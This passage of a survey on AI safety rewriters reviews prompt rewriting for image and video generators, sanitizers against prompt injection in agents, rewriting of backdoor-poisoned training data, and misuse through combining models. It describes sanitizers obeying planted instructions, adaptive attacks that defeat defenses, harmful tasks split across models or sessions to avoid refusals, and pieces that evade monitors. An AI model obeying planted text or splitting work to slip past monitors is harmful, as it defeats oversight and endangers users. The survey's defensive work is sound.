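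With a small rewriter of 1.8 billion parameters, VALOR missed 33.3% of the prompts in Intent-452 that it should have caught, compared with 3.9% with DeepSeek. The share of unsafe pictures was almost the same, at 5.5% with the small rewriter and 5.1% with DeepSeek. Most of these prompts hadn't produced an unsafe picture even without a safeguard, so catching more of them made little difference. A developer who measured only the accuracy of the text detectors would think that the larger model protected users far better.

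Liang and colleagues report two rates of unsafe videos for Open-Sora with T2VShield on the same test set, 17.2% in the main comparison and 22.4% in a test of the separate components, and don't explain the difference. GPT-4o judged the videos. Human raters found a similar improvement in the main comparison, with the share of unsafe videos falling from 56.0% to 19.6%.

The delays vary widely. According to *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation*, VALOR adds between 0.575 and 2.54 seconds per prompt, depending on the models. SPOT took 0.38 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on very fast hardware, including the time to generate the picture. Lee and colleagues found it 22.4% faster than VALOR and 61.1% faster than Iterative Prompt Refinement, whose developers list the extra computation as a limitation. T2VShield needed about 17 seconds per video (1,700.8 seconds for 100 videos), which may be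 tolerable because people already wait for video.

None of the developers report a test with an attacker who knew how the defense worked. VALOR and SPOT each faced four published attack methods, which other researchers had devised before either system existed. VALOR removed at least 98% of the unsafe content, and SPOT's unsafe rate rose from 4% to at most 6%. The evidence for Iterative Prompt Refinement is a few sample pictures made with DALL·E 3. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know what filters are in place but can revise a request after seeing the video. Their tests used fixed prompts. These results are useful for existing attacks, but they probably overstate how safe the systems are, because an attacker who had studied one could target its particular checks.

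### What safety costs in fidelity

Lee and colleagues prove that a system can't make a risky prompt safer without changing what the generator draws. Their measure of change is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to any one set of pictures. Write $G$ for the system with the safeguard and $u(G \mid c)$ for the average risk of its pictures. Then

$$u(G \mid c) \ge u(G^* \mid c) - \text{TV}\big(G(\cdot \mid c),\ G^*(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

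If a prompt has an average risk of 0.6 and the limit is 0.05, the total variation must be at least 0.55. For a prompt already within the limit, the minimum is zero. The researchers call the theorem elementary, but it supports their view that a safeguard should change only the prompts that need it.

The theorem sets a minimum for the change, but SPOT changes more than it has to by also altering the style and mood. Its instructions call for a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, and this takes priority over the atmosphere the user wanted. One test prompt described xenophobic graffiti defacing a wall in a multicultural neighborhood. Given a scrambled version of it, SPOT produced a prompt for a "vibrant mural celebrating diversity and unity". That picture is harmless, but it is nearly the opposite of what a newspaper would need to illustrate an article about racism. The distance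 measure may not fully capture the reversal, since the wall and the neighborhood are still there.

The usual tests of fidelity would miss this because they use ordinary COCO captions, which describe photographs of things like streets or meals and rarely come near a safety limit. The share of captions that a system leaves unchanged is a good measure of needless interference, but it is little help in judging how the system handles difficult requests that are legitimate.

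The prompts in Intent-452 are closer to such requests. They include health warnings, Holocaust education and notices of forbidden behavior, and VALOR wrongly flagged at most 2.0% of the acceptable ones. That is a good result, although VALOR's developers built the test. A rewriter has even less room to compromise when it must copy words exactly, as on a sign.

VALOR's detectors matter for fidelity because they decide which requests get rewritten. In an experiment on Value-412, the developers removed the detectors and had the system rewrite every prompt. It then missed no unsafe prompts but altered every acceptable one. With the detectors, it missed 11.2% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the acceptable ones.

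In Iterative Prompt Refinement, the balance depends on the size of the bonus that the refiner receives during training for keeping a picture. When the developers raised the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5, the unsafe rate after three rounds rose from 13% to 29%. A developer who raised it to stop needless rewriting could easily undo much of the protection.

Repeated revision can also cause semantic drift. With the smaller refiner, the unsafe rate fell from 18% after one round to 13% after three, but a score for how well the picture matched the original request also fell, from 0.2329 to 0.2122. The larger refiner's score fell much less, from 0.2446 to 0.2385, perhaps partly because it stopped more often.

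Iterative Prompt Refinement and SPOT both guard against drifting from the user's original request. Iterative Prompt Refinement always works from that request and the latest picture, rather than from its own previous prompt. SPOT measures every candidate's distance from the original request, even when it generates new candidates from a rewrite. Neither protection works if a service later submits the rewritten prompt as a new request, for example when a user asks for a variation on an earlier picture, because the system would then treat its own rewrite as what the user intended. SPOT changed more than a fifth of its own outputs on a second pass, so repeated rewriting could move a picture steadily further from what the user first asked for.

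### Which failures each check can catch

A check on the rewritten text can catch pass-through if the harmful meaning is still recognizable. It can also catch amplification or a takeover if the rewriter writes something that looks harmful. It can't catch misreading, which happens later, when the text encoder and the generator process the words.

SPOT's developers measured how often a text check misses prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. They took 1,000 prompts from the unsafe half of CoProV2, scored the text of each without rewriting it, and then scored one picture made from it. Of the 50 prompts whose text scored safest, 21 led to pictures that failed the picture check. Not all 21 would have been harmful by ordinary standards, because under the check's instructions a picture must be suitable for toddlers and any doubt counts as unsafe. The check rejected 95.6% of the 1,000 pictures, whereas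 the separate classifiers that Lee and colleagues used as judges generally flag about half of the pictures from such prompts.

An image check examines only the final image, so it can catch all four failures but can't identify the cause. A developer also needs the original request and the rewritten prompt to know whether to fix the rewriter or the generator.

Some harms, such as the historical errors in Google's Gemini pictures, can be seen only by comparing the picture with the request. The model in Iterative Prompt Refinement receives both, so it could in principle detect such a mismatch. But its training rewarded low Q16 scores and a general resemblance to the request, and the published tests don't cover historical errors.

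These studies cover takeover of the rewriter less than any other failure. Their test prompts ask for harmful pictures or videos, and they report no separate test of text containing instructions for the rewriter. T2VShield's check of its own rewrite would be a weak defense against takeover, because the model that followed the planted instructions would also check the result. The later check of the video is more independent, because the planted text need not be present at that stage.

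### When the checker shares the rewriter's blind spots

Suppose again that scarves are forbidden, and the rewriter doesn't recognize a snood, a closed loop of knitted wool, as a kind of scarf. If another copy of the same model checks the new prompt, it will probably approve the snood for the same reason, so the check adds little protection where the rewriter is weakest.

T2VShield's design carries this risk, and its component tests suggest that the model's self-check achieves little. With no defense, 52.9% of the attacks on Open-Sora succeeded. Simple rewriting by LLaVA, the open model that T2VShield uses, reduced this to 51.1%, and the full sequence of explaining, listing risks, rewriting and checking reduced it to 44.7%. Adding the retrieved examples, which gave the model information it didn't already have, produced the largest drop, to 29.7%. Adding the video check reduced the rate to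 22.4%. Liang and colleagues didn't test the self-check separately, so its exact contribution is unknown.

SPOT has a similar weakness. The same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes the candidates and estimates their risk. The picture checker, SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, belongs to the same family. Its safety training and access to the picture should remove some of the shared errors, but both models may still fail to recognize the same symbol or gesture. Lee and colleagues judged the final pictures with Q16 and the nudity detector NudeNet, neither of which is part of SPOT. The 4% unsafe rate was therefore not measured by SPOT's own models, although those two classifiers can also miss unsafe content.

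Retrying can make a checker's blind spot worse. SPOT and Iterative Prompt Refinement both generate new pictures until the checker approves one or the attempts run out. If the checker reliably rejects scarves but overlooks snoods, the system will discard the pictures with scarves and may stop at the first one with a snood. The approved pictures then contain a larger share of the checker's mistakes than a single round would produce. More attempts help only if the rewrites also make the pictures safer.

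A good picture check doesn't fully compensate for a poor rewriter either. Lee and colleagues kept SPOT's picture checker the same and varied the size of the language model that wrote and scored the prompts. With a half-billion-parameter model, 12% of the pictures for CoProV2 were unsafe, compared with 2% for the best of the larger models. The checker may have overlooked some of the unsafe pictures, and SPOT may have returned others after running out of attempts. Refusing when attempts run out would prevent only the second kind of failure. To catch the overlooked pictures, a developer would need a differently trained checker, tested on pictures the existing one approves.

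## Rewriters that clean untrusted text for language models

The rewriters in image and video systems work on requests from the service's own users. An AI agent also reads text written by strangers, such as web pages, e-mails and database search results. Anyone who can add words to that text can try to give the agent orders, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a hotel's reviews, and one reviewer has written that any language model reading the page should write about turnips instead. If the agent writes about turnips, the attack has worked. The mistake would be more serious with an agent that can send e-mails or make payments.

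Like the image rewriters, the agent's model receives its instructions and the material it reads in a single input. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) write in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* that models cannot reliably separate "what to do" from "what to read".

A sanitizer tries to remove planted instructions from text before the agent reads it. If the sanitizer is itself a language model, it is vulnerable to the same instructions. It must read each one, recognize it as an instruction and leave it out without following it. If it follows one, the attacker has taken over the sanitizer, and the agent receives whatever the sanitizer wrote.

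### Rewriters that obeyed the text they were cleaning

Datta and colleagues measured takeover most clearly when they tested paraphrasing, one of nine existing defenses they compared with their own. In this defense, a language model rewords the retrieved text before the main model reads it, in the hope that a planted instruction won't survive. When the researchers inspected the results on AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests, they found that the paraphrasing model had carried out the planted task itself in 82.7% of cases. The main model then had no planted instruction left to follow, so its final answers appeared safe.

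The planted task was only to print a fixed word. Datta and colleagues point out that a hijacked paraphraser without tools may do little damage, because it can't send an e-mail or delete a file. But it still writes the text that the main model reads next. A tester who looked only at the final answers would have missed the takeover and might have recommended paraphrasing as a good defense.

Rewriters that prepare training material have the same problem. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) examines models that turn documents into questions and answers for training another model. The researchers planted a short instruction in the middle of each passage and tested six open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The models obeyed 87.7% of the time, averaged over 17 types of instruction. The larger models weren't reliably safer. When one planted instruction conflicted directly with the requested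 task, the smallest Qwen3 model obeyed it 26% of the time and the largest 95%. The researchers think the small model kept to its task mainly because it couldn't carry out the planted instruction.

Stronger commercial models are better at resisting planted instructions, but not in every kind of document. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in long documents and tested GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-5 obeyed them in at most 13% of cases on each of five kinds of task, but in 68% of cases when the document was computer code.

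### Writing a new text or deleting from the old one

Sanitizers differ in how much they can change a text. A rewriter generates a new version word by word. It can repair a broken sentence or keep a table correctly formatted, but nothing in the method prevents it from adding an instruction.

A deletion-only sanitizer has much less freedom. It divides the text into pieces $S_1, \dots, S_n$, which may be sentences or single tokens, chooses a set $R$ of pieces to remove, and returns the rest in their original order:

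$$T' = (S_i : i \notin R)$$

Even a badly mistaken sanitizer can't add words of its own, because every word of $T'$ comes from the original. It can still change the meaning, for example by removing "not" from "Do not feed the ducks". Removing whole sentences keeps the grammar intact but carries a similar risk. If the text on a museum's page is "Entry is free. This applies only on Sundays", removing the second sentence makes entry seem free every day.

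A deletion can therefore cause amplification even if the sanitizer adds nothing. Pass-through can also occur if the sanitizer misses the planted instruction and leaves it in.

PromptArmor, a defense that several of these studies tested, falls between the two designs. A language model flags passages as suspected injections, and ordinary software finds the closest matches in the original text and deletes them. An injection might cause the model to flag nothing, but the agent never receives text that the model wrote.

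### A firewall that rewrites what tools return

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied a sanitizer at the rewriting end of this scale. An agent calls tools, such as a calendar or a banking service, and reads what they return. The researchers placed a language model, which they called a tool-output firewall, between the tools and the agent.

The firewall receives the user's original task and the tool's output. Its instructions are to remove anything that would make the agent do something unrelated to the task, while keeping the format and any personal information. It returns a short explanation, a verdict on whether the tool's output was safe, and the cleaned text. The published procedure passes the cleaned text to the agent without comparing it with the original. Adding a comparison would be sensible, because software could flag any sentence in the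 cleaned text that had no counterpart in the original.

The researchers tested the firewall on four public benchmarks with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no firewall | Attack success, with firewall | Tasks completed without an attack, no firewall | Tasks completed without an attack, with firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
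| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AgentDojo has 949 security tests, set in a bank, a travel agency, an office and the messaging service Slack. In the main comparison, the firewall stopped every attack, and the agent completed 69.2% of its tasks under attack, up from 50.0% without the firewall. When there was no attack, the firewall lowered the completion rate by about 9 percentage points in the main table, but an appendix table lists a rate of 67.7% with the firewall, which would make the drop about 15 points.

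Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the firewall in place. They attribute two of the failures to the firewall deleting something the agent needed and seven to mistakes by the agent. But the rewritten text may have contributed to those mistakes even where it contained all the necessary facts, because the researchers chose tasks on which performance had dropped in at least two of three runs. They also report that the firewall had no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the two failures they attribute to its deletions.

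The same team tried a second firewall, which removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to its tools. Used alone, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo only to 18.2%. Adding it to the first firewall left the rate at zero but considerably lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, to 58.4%.

*CausalArmor* (2026) includes another sanitizer that rewrites text. It is instructed to keep only the facts relevant to the user's request and to return the cleaned text without explanation. It could therefore remove more useful material than the firewall does, and a developer would have no explanation of the changes to check.

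### Deleting the words that a model obeys

PISanitizer, developed at Pennsylvania State University, also uses a language model but never passes on anything the model writes. It deliberately lets the untrusted text take over the model and observes which words cause this.

The software gives the untrusted text to an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tells it to follow any instructions in the text. The model generates a single token, used only as a probe. Language models have many layers, each with several attention heads, and every head assigns weights to the earlier tokens that influence the next one. If the text contains an instruction, the model is likely to give its words high weights.

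Write $a_k^{lh}$ for the weight that token $k$ receives from head $h$ in layer $l$, and $H$ for the number of heads in a layer. The token's score is

$$s_k = \max_l \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh}$$

The software averages a token's weights within each layer and uses the highest average as the token's score. If the weights are 0.01 and 0.03 in one layer and 0.10 and 0.20 in another, the averages are 0.02 and 0.15, and the score is 0.15. Taking the maximum prevents the many uninformative layers from diluting a strong signal.

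Planted instructions usually consist of several words in a row, so the software smooths the scores along the text and groups neighboring peaks. It deletes the highest-scoring group if its score exceeds a threshold, then repeats the process up to five times in case there are more injections. The developers argue that this puts attackers in a dilemma, because a more compelling instruction attracts more attention and is therefore more likely to be deleted.

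Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six tasks from LongBench, a benchmark whose inputs typically run from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. The table shows some of their comparisons with other sanitizers, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model and a standard attack that combines several known techniques. HotpotQA consists of questions about several documents. In passage retrieval, the model must find which of 30 paragraphs a summary describes.

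| Defense | How it cleans the text | Attack success across the six tasks | HotpotQA score without an attack | Passage retrieval score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27–97% | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| PromptArmor | A model points, software deletes | 24–75% | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| DataFilter | A trained model rewrites | 0–30% | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| PISanitizer | Deletes tokens | 0–1% | 0.59 | 1.00 |

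DataFilter's drop from 1.00 to 0.33 suggests that a model can lose much of a long text when it has to reproduce it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because DataFilter's developers designed it mainly for short texts, and PISanitizer's developers ran the test. PISanitizer removed an average of only 0.81 tokens from documents that contained no injection, and cleaning took about 1.8 seconds.

PISanitizer was less precise when the text contained an attack. On average, about a fifth of the tokens it deleted were legitimate, and it left about a tenth of the planted tokens behind. The remaining planted tokens rarely had any effect, but deleting legitimate ones hurt code completion, where the score was 0.42 without an attack and between 0.35 and 0.40 after PISanitizer had cleaned an attacked file. A program can stop making sense when it loses a single symbol, but a government report can usually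 still be summarized after losing a few words.

The near-zero attack success rates may be slightly too low. For the attack in the table, the researchers counted a success only if the answer began with what the attacker wanted. Datta and colleagues criticize this scoring because a model may do the user's task first and then obey the planted instruction. When they counted obedience anywhere in the answer, SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, failed in up to 38.0% of cases on AlpacaFarm. PISanitizer probably doesn't fail that often, since the scores on most tasks returned almost exactly to their level without an attack.

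*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes Rennervate, a system that also deletes individual tokens based on attention. Rennervate uses the attention of the same model that performs the user's task, so it doesn't need a helper model, which the researchers warn might itself be open to injection. But a developer can't use it with a commercial model whose internals are secret, whereas PISanitizer can clean text for any model.

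### Deleting the sentences that conflict with the task

SONAR, the method that Datta and colleagues developed at the University of Utah, goes further in avoiding takeover because its central model cannot write text. The model is a small classifier that takes two sentences and estimates the probability that one implies the other, $p_e$, and the probability that it contradicts the other, $p_c$. A planted instruction can mislead the classifier, but it can only change the few numbers that the classifier outputs.

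SONAR splits the untrusted text into sentences and compares each sentence $S_i$ with the user's instruction $I$ in both directions:

$$a_i = p_e(I, S_i) - p_c(I, S_i), \qquad c_i = p_c(S_i, I)$$

A low $a_i$ means the instruction conflicts with the sentence, and a high $c_i$ means the sentence conflicts with the instruction. An ordinary fact in a document neither follows from "Summarize this page" nor contradicts it, so both numbers are near zero. An order to do something else should move them further from zero.

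How far it stands out depends on the document, so SONAR measures each number in standard deviations from that document's own average, written $z$, and adds the two:

$$q_i = z(c_i) + z(-a_i)$$

In a technical manual, for example, most sentences might have a contradiction score of about 0.01. A fixed limit of 0.50 would miss a planted order with a score of 0.20, even though that score is far above the manual's normal range. SONAR marks sentences with unusually high totals, along with any that a separate test identifies as commands.

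It then removes neighboring sentences that also conflict with the task or are closely linked to a marked one. Deleting only the marked sentences let one type of attack succeed 25.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the full method.

With Llama 3 8B as the main model, at most 1.9% of attacks succeeded on the AlpacaFarm benchmark. On the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, the rates ranged from 0% to 8.7% for the planted tasks the researchers discuss. The next table gives the results on BIPIA, in which the planted instruction can be anywhere in the text. Task fidelity measures how well the model did what the user asked.

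| BIPIA task | Attack success: no defense | Paraphrasing | SONAR | Task fidelity: no defense | Paraphrasing | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 32.5% | 16.5% | 2.0% | 51.0% | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| Code | 83.0% | 53.1% | 15.0% | 10.5% | 53.1% | 44.7% |
| Questions | 26.5% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 54.7% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| Abstracts | 32.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 69.3% |

SONAR allowed far fewer attacks than paraphrasing, but paraphrasing had higher fidelity on three of the four tasks. Datta and colleagues attribute paraphrasing's good results to the paraphraser carrying out planted instructions itself. Code was the hardest case for SONAR, as expected, because the method looks for sentences.

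SONAR's main drawback is that it normally deletes at least one sentence even when nothing looks suspicious, as a precaution against well-disguised injections. On AlpacaFarm texts without an attack, this lowered fidelity by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the main model. The researchers consider the loss negligible because a text has other sentences, but these texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so the method often deleted a large part of the material. The small drop in fidelity suggests that many of the tasks didn't depend much on the deleted sentence.

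BIPIA's scoring also penalizes deletion only lightly. A model that correctly says the text doesn't contain enough information gets two points out of three. If a sanitizer removes the sentence that contained the answer, the score falls by only a third, even though the user gets nothing useful.

SONAR took 0.04 seconds on texts without an injection and up to 0.33 seconds on texts with one. DataFilter took about 0.6 seconds because it had to write out a cleaned version of the text.

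### How much the benchmarks prove

Bhagwatkar and colleagues treat their firewall's near-perfect results as a reason to distrust the benchmarks. The firewall is an ordinary model given a simple instruction, which they didn't adjust for any of the four benchmarks, yet it matched or beat much more complicated defenses. They conclude that the benchmarks' attacks are too weak. Many use fixed phrases or formatting that a modern model easily recognizes. In InjecAgent, the supposedly stronger attacks worked less often than the basic ones against an undefended GPT-4o (3.8% compared with 8.3%), perhaps because they looked more obviously malicious.

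The researchers also found errors in how the benchmarks keep score:

- In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amount of a bill, so the agent fails the user's task even if it ignores the attacker. Other tasks count as failures if the agent sends the right message and then an extra one. Correcting these problems raised the share of tasks an undefended agent completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.
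- Agent Security Bench forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success without any defense fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.
- InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a defense that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

Some of these errors make the defenses look worse than they are. The forced tools in Agent Security Bench make agents look too vulnerable, and they probably account for some of the 16.3% of attacks that the firewall failed to stop. The paper's abstract describes "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, which is inconsistent with the paper's own 16.3% figure. The weak attacks are the more important problem, because they can make a poor sanitizer look as good as an excellent one.

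*Self-Study Reconsidered* supports this argument but doesn't make it. The paper compared three ways of cleaning passages before the models read them. PromptArmor, which relies on a language model, reduced obedience to planted instructions from 87.7% to 66.3%. A trained classifier reduced it to 22.0% but deleted 7% of the legitimate text. A list of keywords and patterns did best, reducing it to 12.6% while keeping nearly all of the legitimate text. For the list to beat a language model by this much, most of the planted instructions must have been easy to recognize from their wording.

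PromptArmor's results also depend heavily on the test. Its developers reported that, with PromptArmor in place, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 0.47% of cases. The rate was 66.3% in *Self-Study Reconsidered* and 24% to 75% on PISanitizer's long documents. Some of the difference may come from the models involved, and PISanitizer's developers built their own version of PromptArmor because they found no public code.

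### Attackers who know the defense

An attacker who knows how a sanitizer works can tailor the planted text to it. Under such attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the tool-output firewall failed in 30.0% of cases and PromptArmor in 75.5%. The highest failure rates were 4% for PISanitizer and 2.4% for SONAR. One attack on SONAR also lowered task fidelity to between 67% and 69%, so an attacker who failed to gain control could still degrade the answer.

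These figures don't establish that deletion works better than rewriting, because the attackers pursued different goals against different models, and each team designed the attacks on its own system. Several of PISanitizer's developers have since built a common testing platform. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) used it in *PIArena* to evaluate eight defenses, including PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor. They found that leading defenses often did well on some tasks and poorly on others, and that adaptive attacks got past many of them.

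They also describe a limit that applies to every design in this section. Sometimes the attacker wants the model to do the user's task but get it wrong. If a user asks when a museum opens and the web page gives a false time, the page contains no instruction for a sanitizer to remove. This is ordinary disinformation, and to stop it the system would need to check whether the statement is true.

### Removing poison from training data

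*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) applies rewriting to training data that an attacker may have poisoned. In a common attack called a backdoor, poisoned examples teach a model to behave harmfully whenever a particular phrase appears. The researchers' rewriter receives each training example together with similar examples known to be harmless, and writes a safe version before training begins. Across five attacks and four models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, compared with 40.2% for rewriting without the harmless examples. The method also helped against poison with no trigger phrase. Training on data in which 2% of the examples were malicious raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%, but only to 33.4% if the researchers rewrote the data first. These are large improvements, but the remaining rates would be unacceptable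 in a product. An instruction that a sanitizer misses on a web page affects the task in progress, and a later check may still catch the result. Poison that a rewriter misses has a longer effect, because the model learns from it and can then behave harmfully for any user whose request contains the trigger. Halloran and Bhatt cite earlier work in which backdoors survived further safety training. However, no user is waiting for an answer, so the developer has time to inspect the rewritten data before training on it.

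## When each part is safe and the combination is not

Two models can each pass a safety test and still produce something harmful together. Rewriters, sanitizers and filters usually come with their own test results, so a developer who chooses parts with good results may expect the whole system to be safe.

### Misuse of two models at once

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated this with models that different companies had released separately. In the paper's definition, a person has access to a set of models. At each turn, the person looks at everything the models have produced so far, chooses a model $m$ and a prompt $x$, and receives an output $o = m(x)$. A function $r(o)$ equals 1 if the output is the harmful thing the person wants and 0 otherwise. The person succeeds by reaching $r(o) = 1$ within a fixed number of turns. If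 the set contains only one model, this is the ordinary misuse that developers already test for.

The definition would be meaningless if the person could produce the harmful output without help. Jones and colleagues therefore assume that the work either must be automated or is too hard for a human, and they mainly study the automated case.

The stronger model does the difficult but harmless work, so the attacker doesn't have to get around its safeguards. The weaker model, which seldom refuses, does the rest. The table gives some of the success rates. For each single model, it shows the better of two results, one from attempting the whole task and one from doing both parts itself. DALL·E 3 could attempt only the whole task.

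| Task | Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Explicit images (three sets) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL·E 3 | 2–12% | 0–1% | 14–54% |
| Scripts for hacking | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

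GPT-4 judged the code and the scripts. The researchers labeled the images themselves, without knowing which model had made each one. A fourth task was to write tweets that would lower particular users' opinion of a politician. The combination again did better than either model alone, but GPT-4 simulated the users, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

The first row shows the largest gain that Jones and colleagues found on the code task. The word "safe" is fairly accurate for that row, because Llama 2 70B could rarely do the task and Claude 3 Opus refused it. Mistral 7B, in the second row, already succeeded about a quarter of the time on its own, so the word fits badly there. Some combinations achieved little, such as those with Llama 2 13B, which reached only 4.0% even with the strongest partner.

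Attacks tended to succeed more often when either model improved, so a new release can make an unchanged older model more dangerous. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep reassessing a model after releasing it.

The models in these experiments are several generations old, but later work has found the same weakness in newer ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses a similar design and reports modest gains on computer security questions and larger gains on biology questions. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, cite an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of complete harmful tasks, but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the same tasks when they were divided among separate sessions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) extends the question to agents and relies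 less on a model as judge, because fixed rules alone decide about three quarters of its checks. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that even harmless outputs from a well-protected model can increase another model's harmful abilities.

A company that examines conversations one at a time can't detect this kind of misuse, because no single conversation contains the whole task. *Magnet* (2026) therefore looks for it in what a user accumulates across many sessions.

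### Why safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole

A very small example is enough to make the general argument. Suppose again that scarves are forbidden. One agent has wool and another has knitting needles. Neither can make a scarf alone, but together they can.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this formally. Write $\text{cl}(A)$ for everything that can eventually come from a set of abilities $A$, and $F$ for the forbidden results. A set is safe if $\text{cl}(A)$ and $F$ have nothing in common. With $A$ = {wool} and $B$ = {needles},

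$$\text{cl}(A) \cap F = \emptyset, \qquad \text{cl}(B) \cap F = \emptyset, \qquad \text{cl}(A \cup B) \cap F = \{\text{scarf}\}$$

Two safe sets of abilities can be unsafe together because some rules require two abilities at once. If each ability led to the next by itself, combining two safe sets would always be safe. Spera concedes that this observation is old and that security researchers have studied harmful combinations of permissions for decades. Franco and Gershenson likewise cite McCullough's proof that connecting two secure computer systems can produce an insecure one.

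Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step needing more than one ability at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such steps are common but doesn't measure how often combinations are harmful. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a company that builds AI products, and the paper lists a provisional patent on its methods.

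Franco and Gershenson prove the stronger result that no list of approved agents can solve the problem. Suppose sender 1 always sends the number 1 and sender 2 always sends the number 2. Receiver 1 draws a scarf if it receives a 1, and receiver 2 draws one if it receives a 2. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that permitted every safe pair would have to include all four agents. But that list would also permit sender 1 with receiver 1, and that pair draws a scarf.

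A tester who tried the right number would have exposed the receivers, so one could object that they were never safe. Franco and Gershenson's version avoids this objection. Any forbidden program can be split into two programs, neither of which does what the forbidden one does. Running one on the other's output gives the forbidden result. A monitor that recognized the forbidden program perfectly would approve both pieces.

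*Runaway Reaction* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that users add to an agent. If a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it must be safe too, but the reverse doesn't hold. The first half of that claim assumes that adding a part can only add abilities. A filter removes some, so an unsafe image generator behind a good filter can be a safe product. The theorems therefore show that developers can't determine whether a compound system is more or less safe than its parts if they only test the parts separately, but they don't show that compound systems are less safe.

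### When the developer assembles the system

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, one person chooses the models, writes every prompt and carries the text from one model to the other, so neither model's provider sees both halves of the work. In a product with a safety rewriting layer, the developer chooses the models and fixes their order, and the user normally writes only the original request. The developer can record the rewritten request, compare it with the original and block it before it reaches the generator.

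In Franco and Gershenson's analysis, a monitor can read all the pieces when one agent assembles them, but working out what they do together is difficult. If the pieces are split among agents with separate monitors, each monitor sees only its own piece, and no amount of computing power makes up for that. A developer who reads the text passed between the models can see all the pieces but still has to work out their combined effect. Franco and Gershenson show that deciding whether an agent is safe, even one with limited memory, belongs in the worst case to a class of problems with no known fast solution. An ordinary image request may be much easier to judge.

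Developers also can't tell from the intermediate text alone how the next model will understand it, as DALL·E 3's trouble with negation showed. An attacker might change the text before it reaches that model. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) treats the connections between components as possible targets.

### Harmless things that become harmful in one picture

Parts that are safe separately can also be harmful together within a single request. Suppose an image service forbids images that accuse dogs of eating homework. A picture of a dog is fine, and so is a picture of a torn exercise book, but a picture of the dog beside the torn book breaks the rule.

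In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied real harms, including hateful insinuations, that come from combining safe concepts. They distinguish the model, which turns text into a picture, from the complete system, which also includes text filters, prompt rewriting and checks on the picture. The model can put several things into one scene, but most of the safeguards are in the rest of the system, so testing the model alone can't measure how safe the complete system is.

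The researchers collected 51 pairs of concepts and wrote 5,851 prompts that combined them. They tested ten models that generate pictures from text and three that can also combine or edit pictures. They trained software to judge whether each resulting picture contained both concepts and whether its meaning was unsafe.

If $a$ is the share of pictures containing both things, and $b$ is the share that contain both and are unsafe, the two main measures are

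$$\text{defense rate} = 1 - b, \qquad \text{conditional defense rate} = 1 - \frac{b}{a}$$

The second measure, the conditional rate, leaves out pictures that were safe only because the model failed to draw what the prompt asked for. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, drew both things in 48.6% of cases, and 41.5% of all its pictures were unsafe combinations. Its defense rate was 58.5%, but its conditional rate was 14.7%.

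| Model | Both things in the picture | Defense rate | Conditional defense rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-Image-2 (text only) | 87.8% | 16.0% | 4.2% |

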